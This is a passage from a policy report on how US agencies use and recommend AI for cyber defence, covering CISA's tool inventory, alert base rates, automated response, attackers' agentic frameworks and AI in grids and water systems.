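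CISA describes its own uses of AI in more detail on an undated web page, *CISA Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*. The counts below apply only to this list, which is separate from the department's inventory. It has 12 entries, but one is a duplicate, leaving 11.

| What the tool does | Techniques | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shared threat indicators, such as the address of a hostile server, for reliability | Machine learning, language processing | In operation |
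| Finds personal information in shared threat reports and sends it to a person for review | Language processing | In operation |
| Searches for anomalies in data from an agency or company that has had an incident | Machine learning | Initiation |
| Refines alerts from Einstein, the sensors that watch federal network traffic | Machine learning | Initiation |
| Refines alerts from log data | Machine learning | Initiation |
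| Flags anomalies on the networks of infrastructure operators in the Cyber Sentry monitoring programme | Machine learning, visualisation | Initiation |
| Matches information across feeds of threat intelligence | Machine learning, language processing | Initiation |
| Filters and combines reports of software flaws | Language processing, visualisation | Initiation |
| Helps analysts take malware apart to see how it works | Machine learning | Initiation |
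| Recommends actions to duty officers in CISA's operations centre | Machine learning, language processing, visualisation | Initiation |
| Tests whether AI systems are trustworthy and secure | Machine learning, language processing | Initiation |

Nine of the 11 help directly with cyber defence. The exceptions are the check for personal information, which protects privacy, and the tools for testing AI. Only one of the nine, the scoring of threat indicators, is in operation. The other eight are at "initiation", the first stage of a government system's life, when an agency is still defining what it needs. They include all four tools that look for signs of an intruder in traffic, logs, forensic data and industrial networks.

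All 11 appear to be purpose-built, since CISA describes each by a single task and names no general model. However, "language processing" could include a large language model, so some may use a general model. The only clear example of a general model is an internal generative AI chatbot at CISA, which FedScoop reported was listed in an earlier DHS inventory. The chatbot is not a detection tool, though an analyst could use it to summarise a threat report.

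These labels are not always reliable. The Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS did not check whether each entry was AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses it then listed was not. The department's inspector general reported in February 2025 that DHS had initially left out 66 uses. The listed deployment stages can also be out of date. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), it emerged when DHS revised its inventory in July 2026 that an immigration translation tool listed in January as not yet deployed had been running since June 2025.

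CISA's page is probably out of date too. In November 2025 its chief information officer, Bob Costello, said the agency had started by using AI for office tasks and document summaries. He planned to speed up penetration testing, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to pilot automated patching on low-risk systems, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA to Broaden AI Deployment for Faster Cyber Defense* (2025). None of these appears among the 11.

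Even a current inventory would include little about how well the detection tools work. DHS has to report on testing, human oversight and safeguards for its "high-impact" uses, which are defined much as in NSM-25. A tool that ranks alerts would probably not meet that definition.

### Ten malicious events in ten million

The main difficulty in detection is that attacks are rare. Suppose a large organisation records 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 10,000 false alerts a day along with about 9 correct ones.

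The detector finds 9 of the 10 malicious events. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. The share of alerts that are real is

real share = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the proportion of events that are malicious (one in a million), d is the detection rate (0.9) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.001). The answer is about 0.09%, or one real alert in every 1,100. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the day's alerts take 834 hours, which is more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

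A better detection rate barely helps, because a detector that caught all 10 malicious events would add only one real alert to the same 10,000 false ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could make only 9 false alarms in 10 million events, about 1,100 times fewer than assumed here. A vendor's claim of "99.9% accuracy" therefore means little unless the buyer knows how many events the tool will examine.

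One remedy is to add a second stage in which a language-model assistant reads every alert. If it dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones, analysts receive about 109 alerts, of which 8 or 9 are real, and can read them all in nine hours. However, the whole system then catches 85.5% of malicious events instead of 90%.

Another remedy is to group alerts, because an intruder usually does several suspicious things in a row, whereas random false alarms are scattered. Suppose the 10 malicious events come from two intrusions, each producing five events on one machine within an hour, and the organisation has 5,000 machines. If the software reports a machine only when it has at least three alerts in the same hour, it has a 99% chance of detecting each intrusion. If the 10,000 false alarms fall at random, only about 11 machine-hours a day will have three or more of them.

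| Method | Flagged per day | Real | False for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10,009 alerts | 9 events | 1,111 |
| Detector, then assistant | 109 alerts | 8 or 9 events | 12 |
| Detector, then grouping | 13 machine-hours | 2 intrusions | 5 or 6 |

Grouping looks best here because the example favours it. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, for instance when a software update makes hundreds of computers behave strangely at once, and a patient intruder can spread five actions over five weeks. Security teams therefore combine both remedies and write exceptions for known harmless causes.

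### When software may act without asking

The last column of the table can also guide decisions about automated response. If software acts on every alert, the benefit of stopping one real attack has to exceed the harm from all the mistaken actions that come with it.

A mild response, such as making a user log in again, wastes one minute if the alert is false. With the detector alone, this adds up to 1,111 wasted minutes for each real event, or about 18 hours of staff time spread across the organisation. That may be acceptable for stopping a serious break-in, provided that the login requires something the intruder hasn't stolen. If the response is severe, such as disconnecting a hospital server for an hour, the detector alone would cause more than 1,100 hours of needless disconnection for each real event, which no hospital could accept. Adding the assistant reduces this to 12 hours, which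 is still too much for a server that doctors rely on but perhaps tolerable for a spare laptop.

The right level of automation therefore depends on the action as much as on the model. Australia's advice to automate only narrow, reversible actions that someone has approved beforehand is consistent with this, as is Costello's plan to begin automated patching with low-risk systems. CISA's logging guide says people should review any action with material operational, legal or privacy consequences. In separate guidance on AI agents, CISA and its partners advise against giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

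Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, said that about 600 organisations connect to the intelligence agencies' shared top-secret network. He argued that without clear limits on autonomous systems, one system's action could affect all of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*. Mark Chatelain, his counterpart at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said his agency had successfully built AI into its main work but that cyber defence posed its own difficulties, including finding threats hidden in network data. He wants systems that can respond to an attack within microseconds. People cannot review each action at that speed, so they have to do their review when they set the limits.

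### Evidence that it helps

At an event in May 2026, CISA officials said automation with AI had brought "by far" its biggest gains in security operations (CyberScoop, 2026). Tammy Barbour, CISA's acting chief of application management, said it let the agency's analysts sort alerts "very fast" and concentrate on what matters. This testimony is useful because the officials see the work, but they gave no figures and were speaking at an event for UiPath, a company that sells automation software. Dismissing too many alerts also speeds up sorting, so a convincing result would include how many real intrusions the analysts missed before and after they had the tool.

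The statement is hard to reconcile with CISA's list, where the tools for refining alerts are still at the first stage. Either the list is out of date or the gains come from commercial products that are not on it.

Vendors supply many of the other numbers. For example, Elastic, which sells software that consolidates data, found that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week to consolidating data from disconnected tools, according to MeriTalk. The finding is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much AI reduces the problem.

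CISA has a good method for measuring detection, but it has not published a comparison of AI tools that uses it. Its "red teams" attack organisations that have asked for a test, then report what the defenders noticed. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two such tests at critical infrastructure organisations. At the first, the red team broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved to other systems, and the security team never flagged it. At the second, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt. CISA then gave its red team a starting point inside the network, and the defenders still intercepted part of the attack.

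CISA's lessons from the two tests were mostly about process and communication. The large difference between the two organisations also makes simple before-and-after claims about AI doubtful, because a tool could look excellent at the second and useless at the first. A fair trial would run the same attacks against the same team with and without the tool, or assign the tool at random among many teams.

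Smaller organisations may not have a team to test. *Bridging Cybersecurity Gaps in Small Business Security Operation Centers* (2025), from the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, linked the size of a business to its access to good security tools and threat intelligence, and identified ways AI that analyses behaviour could help analysts. A town water company may gain more from such a tool than a bank would, since it has fewer people to do the work by hand, but it also has fewer people to catch the tool's mistakes.

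### CISA's alert on attackers' AI

Attackers' use of AI has made slow alert sorting more dangerous. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA named five of the "agentic offensive frameworks" attackers used: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations, but CISA did not say how many there were or name the federal agencies.

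On 13 November the FBI published more detail on ARTEX, open-source penetration-testing software that criminals and spies have adopted. In some cases attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, and the true number of installations is probably much higher. The FBI also described a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service, which led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 other organisations.

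Press reports have linked ARTEX to suspected Chinese intrusions into FBI and Agriculture Department systems. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, notes that the FBI's alert did not publicly connect the tool to those breaches or attribute them to China. China denies involvement.

Most of CISA's advice to defenders is conventional: expose fewer systems, patch faster and strengthen logins. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) also lists two measures that limit an intruder who gets in: giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing networks so that someone in one part cannot easily reach another. For detection, CISA recommends storing logs on a separate platform that an intruder cannot alter, and watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outbound traffic. Fixed rules can check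 for at least the first two of these signs, so an organisation can follow the advice without buying AI.

This conservatism is reasonable, since the frameworks rely on familiar methods and familiar defences should still stop many of them. Removing an exposed system also produces no false alarms. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, goes further and recommends "defensive minimalism", in which organisations keep only the open ports, plugins and supplier connections they can justify. He argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but cheap AI agents can closely examine everyone's forgotten websites and old software, so obscure organisations can no longer count on being overlooked.

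The conventional advice is weaker on what to do once an attacker is inside. Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roth said that an alert can arrive in seconds, but that the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour". In the example above, an analyst working through 10,000 alerts in order would almost certainly be too late.

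The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reached a similar view in a draft briefing based partly on a private meeting with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had already suffered such attacks. It listed approval chains that still require human sign-off among the hardest gaps to close. This is in tension with CISA's rule that people should review consequential actions. Managers can reconcile the two by deciding before an attack which machines software may isolate by itself and which need a named person's approval. In its alert, CISA covers part of this by telling organisations to designate people with authority to contain an attack.

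An attacking agent that tries hundreds of things in a few minutes produces a burst of activity that grouping catches, and Help Net Security notes that the current frameworks trade stealth for speed. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends decoys, such as a fake server or password file that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because there is so little innocent activity around them. CISA published its own guide to decoys in September and said that their alerts tend to be trustworthy, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. An organisation could reasonably let software cut off a machine that opens a decoy password file, even if it would never allow that in response to an anomaly detector's alert. The Cloud Security Alliance cautions that decoys will have to change as the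 attackers' agents do.

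## AI in power grids, water systems and other industrial operations

A town may lose water pressure if security software wrongly cuts off the controller of a pumping station, while the same mistake with an office laptop interrupts one employee's work. Officials therefore accept less automation in operational technology than on office networks, and much of their advice concerns the harm that AI itself could do in industrial systems.

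### How operational technology differs from office computing

The computers that run a dam or a wastewater plant can injure people. For this reason, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint document from nine agencies in seven countries, uses "safety" to mean only physical safety.

Plants also keep controllers for decades, and many of these controllers lack standard data formats and have little spare computing power. An AI tool may need extra hardware just to read the sensors.

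How quickly an AI model must respond depends on the industrial process. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, and the relays that protect a high-voltage line typically have about six cycles, or a tenth of a second, to disconnect a fault. A model in a distant data centre that takes one second to answer would be ten times too slow for this, but the same delay hardly matters for a tank that takes hours to fill.

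A plant that runs day and night has few chances to install a patch. Staff may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and they often need the manufacturer to confirm that the patch won't disturb the process. The three-day deadline that CISA set for the worst flaws in federal systems would be impractical in many plants, so detection and containment matter more.

Traffic on industrial networks is repetitive. The same controller may query the same sensor every second for years, so defenders can notice unusual traffic more easily than on an office network.

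Engineers often describe these systems with the Purdue Model, which has levels 0 to 5. In a waterworks, level 0 is the sensors and pumps, level 1 is the controllers, and level 2 is the screens staff use to supervise one process. Level 3 covers the whole site, including the "historian", a database of past readings, and levels 4 and 5 are the office networks. According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data copied out of the plant. Some newer controllers can run a small trained model themselves.

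### Running a system and defending it

Official lists often mix tools that defend a system with tools that run it more cheaply or smoothly. One way to separate them is to ask whether an operator would still want the tool if nobody ever attacked. A utility would still want to forecast electricity demand, but not to run software that detects intruders.

Some AI tools serve both operations and security, which makes it easy to count them as security tools. CISA, for example, combines measuring operations, detecting threats and choosing security measures in a single entry on office-level AI. The executive summary of *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise mentions better business operations and better tools against cyber threats in one sentence.

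The largest official collection of AI uses dates from April 2024, when DHS published safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners. Biden's 2023 order required the lead agency for each sector to assess the risks of AI, and the agencies also identified more than 150 beneficial uses. CISA sorted these into ten categories, which Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* describes. DHS did not separate defence from efficiency, so the last column below applies the question about attackers.

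| Category | What AI does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Operational awareness | Gives a clearer view of an organisation's operations | Both |
| Performance optimisation | Makes processes more efficient | Efficiency |
| Automation of operations | Handles routine work such as data entry | Efficiency |
| Event detection | Spots particular events or changes | Both |
| Forecasting | Predicts trends from past and current data | Efficiency |
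| Research and development | Helps to develop products and technologies | Efficiency |
| Systems planning | Helps to design systems such as computer networks | Both |
| Customer service automation | Answers common questions and processes orders | Efficiency |
| Modelling and simulation | Imitates real situations | Both |
| Physical security | Helps to guard a site | Defence |

According to Dark Reading's *Feds*, the top categories were operational awareness, performance optimisation and automation of operations. Physical security is the only category specifically about attackers, and it deals with people breaking into sites. Cyber defence has no category of its own, although the sector agencies named it among the long-standing problems that AI might help to solve. The figure of 150 uses is therefore poor evidence that AI was defending infrastructure in 2024.

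The agencies' 2024 figures do not count working systems. The agencies reported that operators had mostly automated functions that were already partly automatic, and that the most common uses involved predictive AI. Adoption was lower for forecasting, optimisation, modelling and simulation, where the outputs are less certain or the logic more complex. Optimisation could still be a top category if the agencies listed many uses that few operators had adopted. DHS noted that generative AI might change the pattern in later assessments, so the 2024 figures may already be out of date.

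DHS based its advice on the four functions in NIST's risk framework: govern, map, measure and manage. A water company with a model that detects leaks would name someone responsible for it, record where it runs and who supplied it, track how often it is wrong, and correct or remove it if it makes too many errors. These steps are sensible for any AI tool, but the guidelines deal with the risks of AI and would not help the company choose a tool for catching intruders. They group those risks into three categories, which DHS used again in its November 2024 framework.

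### Five uses and how they fail

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Value against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection on sensor data | Flow, pressure, voltage, temperature and commands to machines | A warning that readings do not fit together | Direct |
| Predictive maintenance | Vibration, temperature and repair records | An estimate of which machine will fail, and when | Little |
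| Load forecasting | Weather, calendar and past demand | Expected demand for each hour | Little |
| Grid planning | Lines, power stations, future demand and possible failures | Combinations of failures that would overload the grid | Indirect |
| Outage response | Customers' reports, meter signals and positions of repair crews | The likely fault and an order of repairs | During recovery |

An anomaly detector on an office network learns what people normally do. In a plant, it can also check sensor readings against physics. Suppose a pump delivers 100 litres a second to a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, while 60 litres a second flow out. The water level should rise by about 29 centimetres an hour. If an attacker freezes the level reading and the software tolerates a discrepancy of 2 centimetres, it will raise an alarm after about four minutes.

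This check needs only arithmetic, provided the flow readings are trustworthy. A learned model is more useful when engineers can't easily write down the relationship, for example when nobody meters the outflow and the software has to infer it from the time of day and the season.

A model that detects abnormal readings can fail when the plant changes. If the utility fits a stronger pump, the model will treat normal readings as abnormal until someone retrains it, a problem called drift. The model can also fail if an attacker falsifies all the readings consistently. CISA advises training staff to check an AI system against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. For example, someone standing beside a pump can hear it running even if an intruder on the network has falsified the display.

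In predictive maintenance, a model compares a machine's vibration and temperature readings with those recorded before earlier breakdowns. CISA works through a fictional case in which an operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The operator's efficiency targets are to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. The main risk CISA gives is that the operator replaces equipment too early.

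Suppose a company has 100 generators, of which five fail each year, and runs a model every month to predict whether each one will fail. That makes 1,200 predictions a year. If the model catches 80% of the coming failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other predictions, it gives 4 correct warnings and 24 false ones. Only one warning in seven is correct, but an inspection may cost $5,000 and an unexpected failure $500,000. Inspecting after every warning would cost $140,000 and prevent $2 million in losses. Replacing the generator after every warning, at $100,000 each, would cost $2.8 million, more than the failures would have cost.

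A maintenance model is a weak intrusion detector because it is designed to find faults that nobody is trying to hide. An attacker who changes a machine's behaviour slowly could make sabotage look like ordinary wear.

**Load forecasting.** Grid operators forecast electricity demand so that enough power stations are ready. At a peak demand of 20,000 megawatts, a forecast that is 2% too low leaves the operator 400 megawatts short, so it has to keep reserves to cover such errors. Utilities have long made these forecasts with ordinary statistics, which may be one reason the sector agencies reported low adoption of AI for forecasting.

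A machine-learning forecast of demand can be badly wrong in conditions missing from its training data, such as an unprecedented heatwave or the opening of several large data centres. An attacker could also corrupt the weather or meter data. But staff receive the forecast hours ahead, so they have time to compare it with one from a simpler method and with actual demand as it develops.

Grid planners want to know which failures the grid could survive. A grid with 5,000 lines, transformers and generators has about 12.5 million possible pairs of failures. A conventional simulation that takes one second per pair would need 145 days to check them all. Argonne claims its model is 4,000 times faster, which would cut the time to 52 minutes.

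The fast model approximates the physics, and it may be least accurate in the rare states that worry planners most. In under three hours, planners can run the slow simulation on the 10,000 cases the model rates worst. This removes false alarms but doesn't reveal dangerous cases that the model rated as harmless. To estimate how many of those there are, planners need to simulate a random sample of the "harmless" cases and count the errors.

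The results could help defenders decide which pairs of substations most need guards or spare parts, but they could also help a saboteur choose targets. CISA warns that network diagrams and similar engineering records have lasting value to adversaries, and a ranked list of the grid's weak points would be at least as sensitive.

**Outage response.** When the electricity meters in several streets stop reporting at once, software can work out that they all depend on the same transformer and suggest sending a crew there. This saves time after a storm, but a cyber attack may block or falsify the meter signals, so the software could send crews to the wrong place. Its most dangerous error would be to recommend restoring power to a line on which someone is still working, so a person at the site should first confirm that the line is clear.

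### The Energy Department's security research

The Department of Energy is more explicit than DHS about defence. Its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response runs the AI-FORTS research programme with the national laboratories, utilities and universities. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme into defence against attackers' AI ("Secure From AI"), defensive AI tools ("Secure With AI") and protection of the models that energy companies use ("Secure AI"). These parts match the three categories in CISA's 2023 roadmap.

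The defensive part covers detecting and hunting for threats, monitoring industrial networks, spotting anomalies, helping people decide how to respond to incidents, automating security assessments, and continuing to operate while an intruder is inside. Operators would also value some of these for finding ordinary faults.

In August 2026 Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, announced four projects under the programme. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes their goals:

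- **GANDALF** will use large language models to detect and locate threats to the grid from cyber and physical data, and to explain its findings in words. The team will measure accuracy and speed and look for ways to quantify the model's inventions.
- **CALYPSO** will explain the root causes of threats to security staff, with a measure of confidence. It will run on small computers near the equipment, which should reduce delay.
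- **CyPhyAI** will choose and coordinate responses to an attack and either recommend them or carry them out itself, with the aim of preventing one failure from setting off others.
- **STAISYS** will build realistic simulated energy systems and attack the AI inside them.

CyPhyAI is the most ambitious and the riskiest of the four projects. A grid failure can spread faster than people can respond, so there is good reason to automate the response, but disconnecting the wrong line could start the kind of failure the tool is meant to prevent. STAISYS is less exciting, but Sandia will need something like it to find out whether the other three work. All four are research projects with no published results yet.

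The Department of Energy launched a separate test facility, Mjölnir, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in April 2026, and it is already open to utilities, suppliers and researchers. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model that supports grid operations or planning, and the platform attacks it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it handles failures. Users can compare models on the same tests.

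That comparison would help a utility choose between two load forecasters, because vendors' accuracy figures usually come from data that nobody has tampered with. The comparison doesn't test how well a model detects intruders. Mjölnir protects AI, including AI used only for efficiency. Protecting those tools still matters for defence, because connecting one to a control room gives attackers another way in.

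### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial systems. The NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand joined them. They organised the guidance around four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff in it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, what data it needs and what the vendor has built into its products.
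3. Establish rules, responsibilities and tests.
4. Build in human oversight and a way to continue safely when the AI fails.

Under the second principle, operators should first check whether an established tool would be enough. That is good advice for much of the detection work in a small plant, as the tank example suggests.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Language models also usually have some randomness built in, so the same alarm can produce different answers.

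It can be hard to tell whether an AI model is making a safety decision. A model that tells an operator to open a relief valve clearly is, while one that summarises yesterday's alarms for a shift report is not. A model that ranks 200 alarms and puts the pressure warning last falls in between, because the operator still decides but does so without having seen the warning. The agencies recognise this danger when they warn that staff who rely too much on AI can miss critical information that the AI missed. A cautious organisation would keep safety alarms out of any such ranking.

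The agencies also want people involved in critical decisions. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part, partly because problems can escalate before staff notice. Where AI does change control settings, they suggest safety thresholds, separate sensors and points at which a person must step in. They also want records that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

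Human oversight isn't always enough, because people are too slow for some decisions and AI is too unreliable for others. Plants already use simple automatic protections for the fastest decisions. The agencies recommend returning to traditional automation or manual control if an AI system's performance drops below a set limit.

Suppose a waterworks lets a model choose the speed of a pump to save electricity. The controller could accept only speeds between 40% and 80% of the maximum and return to a fixed timetable if the model sends nothing valid for ten seconds. A float switch with no connection to the model or the network could stop the pump when the tank is full. The model's worst mistake would then be to waste some electricity. This works only if the model can't change the limits.

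The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes the skills operators need to run plants manually. Some of the utilities attacked in July 2026 had to run their plants by hand, which would have been harder for a utility that had automated more and practised manual control less.

Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which is close to the exposure that CISA urged water companies to remove in July 2026. The agencies advise operators to ask vendors whether a product can run on site, to insist on being able to switch off its AI features, and to find out where the vendor hosts the model and how it uses their data. When data has to leave the plant, they prefer that the plant send it out, with no standing access from outside, so that a model can analyse the pumps without giving an intruder a route to them.

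The main weakness of the guidance is that following it takes a lot of work. Under it, operators should test AI on separate equipment, watch for drift, keep records, run test attacks on their own systems and revise their emergency plans. BP contributed to the text, as did Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other companies that sell security products. A company of BP's size can do all this, but a town with two water engineers probably can't, so the town may best follow the guidance by leaving AI out of its control system. The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that existing AI standards are mostly for office computing.

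### Finance as a contrast

Banks have better conditions for AI than waterworks do. According to Clifford Chance's *How to Manage AI-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), financial firms have used AI for decades to automate processes, improve customer service, choose investments and detect fraud. Only fraud detection is defensive. The DHS categories also mix defensive and other uses, but in finance the defensive use is long established.

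Fraud detection suits AI because fraud is common and banks soon learn when they have missed it. Customers complain about payments they didn't make, and each complaint gives the bank a labelled example for training. In the intrusion example, only one in every 1,100 alerts was correct because attacks were rare. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, 47% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A bank can also usually correct a mistake with a refund, which a utility can't do if its mistake causes a flood.

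The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), its main report on the subject, was commissioned by Biden's 2023 order and is mostly about risk. It draws on 42 interviews from late 2023 and covers how firms use AI, the threats they face and good practice. The interviews came before most of the progress in general models, so the report is out of date on what AI can do. Its findings about money and staff are probably less dated.

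The most important of those findings is a widening gap between large and small firms. Large banks can build their own AI systems, while smaller ones may have to rely on outside suppliers, as PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported. The Treasury recommended a common vocabulary for AI, a version of NIST's risk framework that covers finance more explicitly, more research on explaining algorithms' decisions, and work on shortages of skilled staff, according to Mintz's *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud* (2024). The Treasury also expected firms to manage AI under existing laws and supervision.

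Small firms struggle to get defensive AI that fits them even in banking, where data is plentiful. Like a town water company, a small bank buys what suppliers offer and can't easily check it. But the bank's customers will tell it within weeks if the tool is missing fraud, while the water company may never face an attack that shows whether its tool works.

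## Purpose-built tools or general models: what the documents expect

Between 2023 and 2026, American officials became more specific about the kind of AI they want defenders to use. CISA's 2023 roadmap did not choose between purpose-built tools and general models, while President Trump's June 2026 order has a section on frontier models. Official advice on industrial equipment still favours narrow tools that engineers can test. There is too little public evidence to show which approach works better for defence.

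### From "AI-enabled software tools" to covered frontier models

When CISA announced its roadmap, it said it would use "AI-enabled software tools" to strengthen cyber defence. The legal definition of AI it adopted is broad enough to cover both purpose-built tools and general models. Its examples, such as translating old code and reading threat reports, lean towards language tasks that a large language model can do, but a separate program could also do each one.

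President Biden gave a stronger hint in October 2023, when he called in Executive Order 14110 for pilots of "AI capabilities, such as large-language models" to find and fix flaws in government software. Language models were only an example, so a department could have complied with an older kind of machine learning. CISA nonetheless focused its pilot mainly on newer products, including those with language models. It also limited the trial to services it already offered and to tasks with a clear definition of accuracy. Those limits suited established security products better than a general model that explores a problem on its own.

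A year later, in NSM-25, Biden gave a reason to prefer general models. In section 1(g) of the White House text, he predicted that systems relying on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability" may do many jobs better than the "individual bespoke tools" then in use. This covers systems that rely on the shared capability "at least in part", which would include a specialist traffic detector with a language model attached. Biden also expected the change to succeed only if agencies redesigned their organisations and information systems to match.

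In section 4.1(j) he called for better coordination between agencies, to gain the "generality and economies of scale" of frontier models. The next subsection told defence and intelligence officials to let agencies research, develop and buy general systems together, with controls on sensitive data. Both provisions concerned national security systems. Military and intelligence agencies already share networks and budgets, so they can arrange a common model more easily than thousands of separate water companies could.

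President Biden's cybersecurity order of January 2025 left room for both purpose-built tools and general models. It gave the Defense Department 270 days to set up a programme to use "advanced AI models for cyber defense". It also ordered a pilot for energy companies, to start within 180 days of the end of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which could cover finding flaws, patching them automatically and detecting abnormal activity in office or industrial systems. Four agencies were told to prioritise funding for large labelled datasets, which developers need to train classifiers.

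Trump replaced that part of the order in June 2025. The White House (2025) kept Biden's opening sentence about the potential of AI for cyber defence but cut the next one, on the government's duty to speed up AI development and deployment. Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* describes the change as scaling back pilot programmes for creating and adopting AI. Trump kept the work on data, giving agencies until 1 November 2025 to open existing datasets to researchers. That helps people who train specialised models, but it doesn't put any tool into service.

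Within a year Trump had ordered much more. Under the White House text of June 2026, CISA must expand programmes that improve "AI-enabled defensive tools", nearly the same phrase as in 2023. A separate item requires CISA to make it easier to obtain security tools "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". Trump thus supported both kinds of tool, but only frontier models have their own section, with a classified test and a voluntary early-access scheme.

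The two presidents also defined the leading models differently. NSM-25 defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Trump's order does not define "frontier model". A model becomes "covered" by crossing a threshold for cyber capability. The wording doesn't require it to be general, so the NSA could in principle designate a model trained only to break into networks. The models that worried officials in 2026, such as Mythos, are general, so this may not matter in practice for some time.

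According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the covered category treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, which can help attackers as well as defenders. The order therefore singles out frontier models both because they make good defensive tools and because they could help attackers.

The expectation is clearer in the programmes that followed. The order doesn't specify a type of model for the new clearinghouse, but according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Gold Eagle aims to apply frontier models to information about software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in June, Nick Andersen promised CISA's federal partners access to specific AI platforms within days. A platform that many agencies share is closer to the arrangement in NSM-25 than to a set of bespoke tools.

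In the December 2025 joint guidance on operational technology, by contrast, the agencies expect predictive models near the machinery and favour established tools where these are good enough. The guidance predates the strongest models of 2026, which may invent fewer facts. But some of its reasons apply however good the model is. Protective relays, for instance, can't wait for a response from a distant data centre.

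### What general models offer

The most obvious advantage of general models is breadth. In one afternoon, the only security employee at a small utility might have to read a supplier's warning, search a log, write a short script and explain the problem to a manager. One general model can help with all four tasks, and the utility would never buy a separate tool for each. The model can also help with problems that the designers of a purpose-built tool did not foresee.

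The same breadth makes mistakes harder to notice. A general model will write a fluent assessment of an industrial protocol that its training barely covered, whereas a traffic detector can't produce an opinion on a supplier's warning at all. In NSM-25, Biden listed poor performance outside the scope of a system's training among the risks agencies had to manage, along with staff relying too much on AI. This objection is strongest where users can't check the answer. They can run a script to see whether it works, but they may not notice for months that an alert was wrongly judged harmless.

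Cost also favours general models, at least at first, because the developer spreads the expense of training over all its customers, while a few buyers have to cover the whole cost of a bespoke tool. But general models can cost more to run. If an organisation records 10 million events a day and a general model reads 500 tokens (short pieces of text) for each one, at $1 per million tokens, reading everything would cost $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. A small classifier could score the same events on the organisation's own computers for a tiny fraction of that.

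A shared model can also fail for every task at once. Suppose an agency has 20 defensive tasks, and any tool has a 2% chance of being out of service on a given day. The agency loses an average of 0.4 tasks a day whether it uses 20 separate tools or one shared model. With the shared model, though, all 20 tasks stop together on about seven days a year, and an attacker who could cause such a failure would have good reason to.

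General models also improve quickly, and a customer may get the better version by changing a setting, while a purpose-built detector stays the same until someone collects new data and retrains it. But a version that is better on average can be worse at one task. It might write better code but dismiss more real alerts, so a careful organisation has to test each version before relying on it, which uses up some of the time saved.

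### What purpose-built tools offer

A narrow tool is easier to test because its users know what it will have to do. If a tool makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Testers therefore need about 3,000 cases without a mistake to show that a tool errs less than once in 1,000 cases. That is feasible for a program that only checks whether a tank's level matches what its pumps are doing. Testing a general model to the same standard on each of 20 jobs would take about 60,000 cases, and the supplier may release a new version before anyone finishes.

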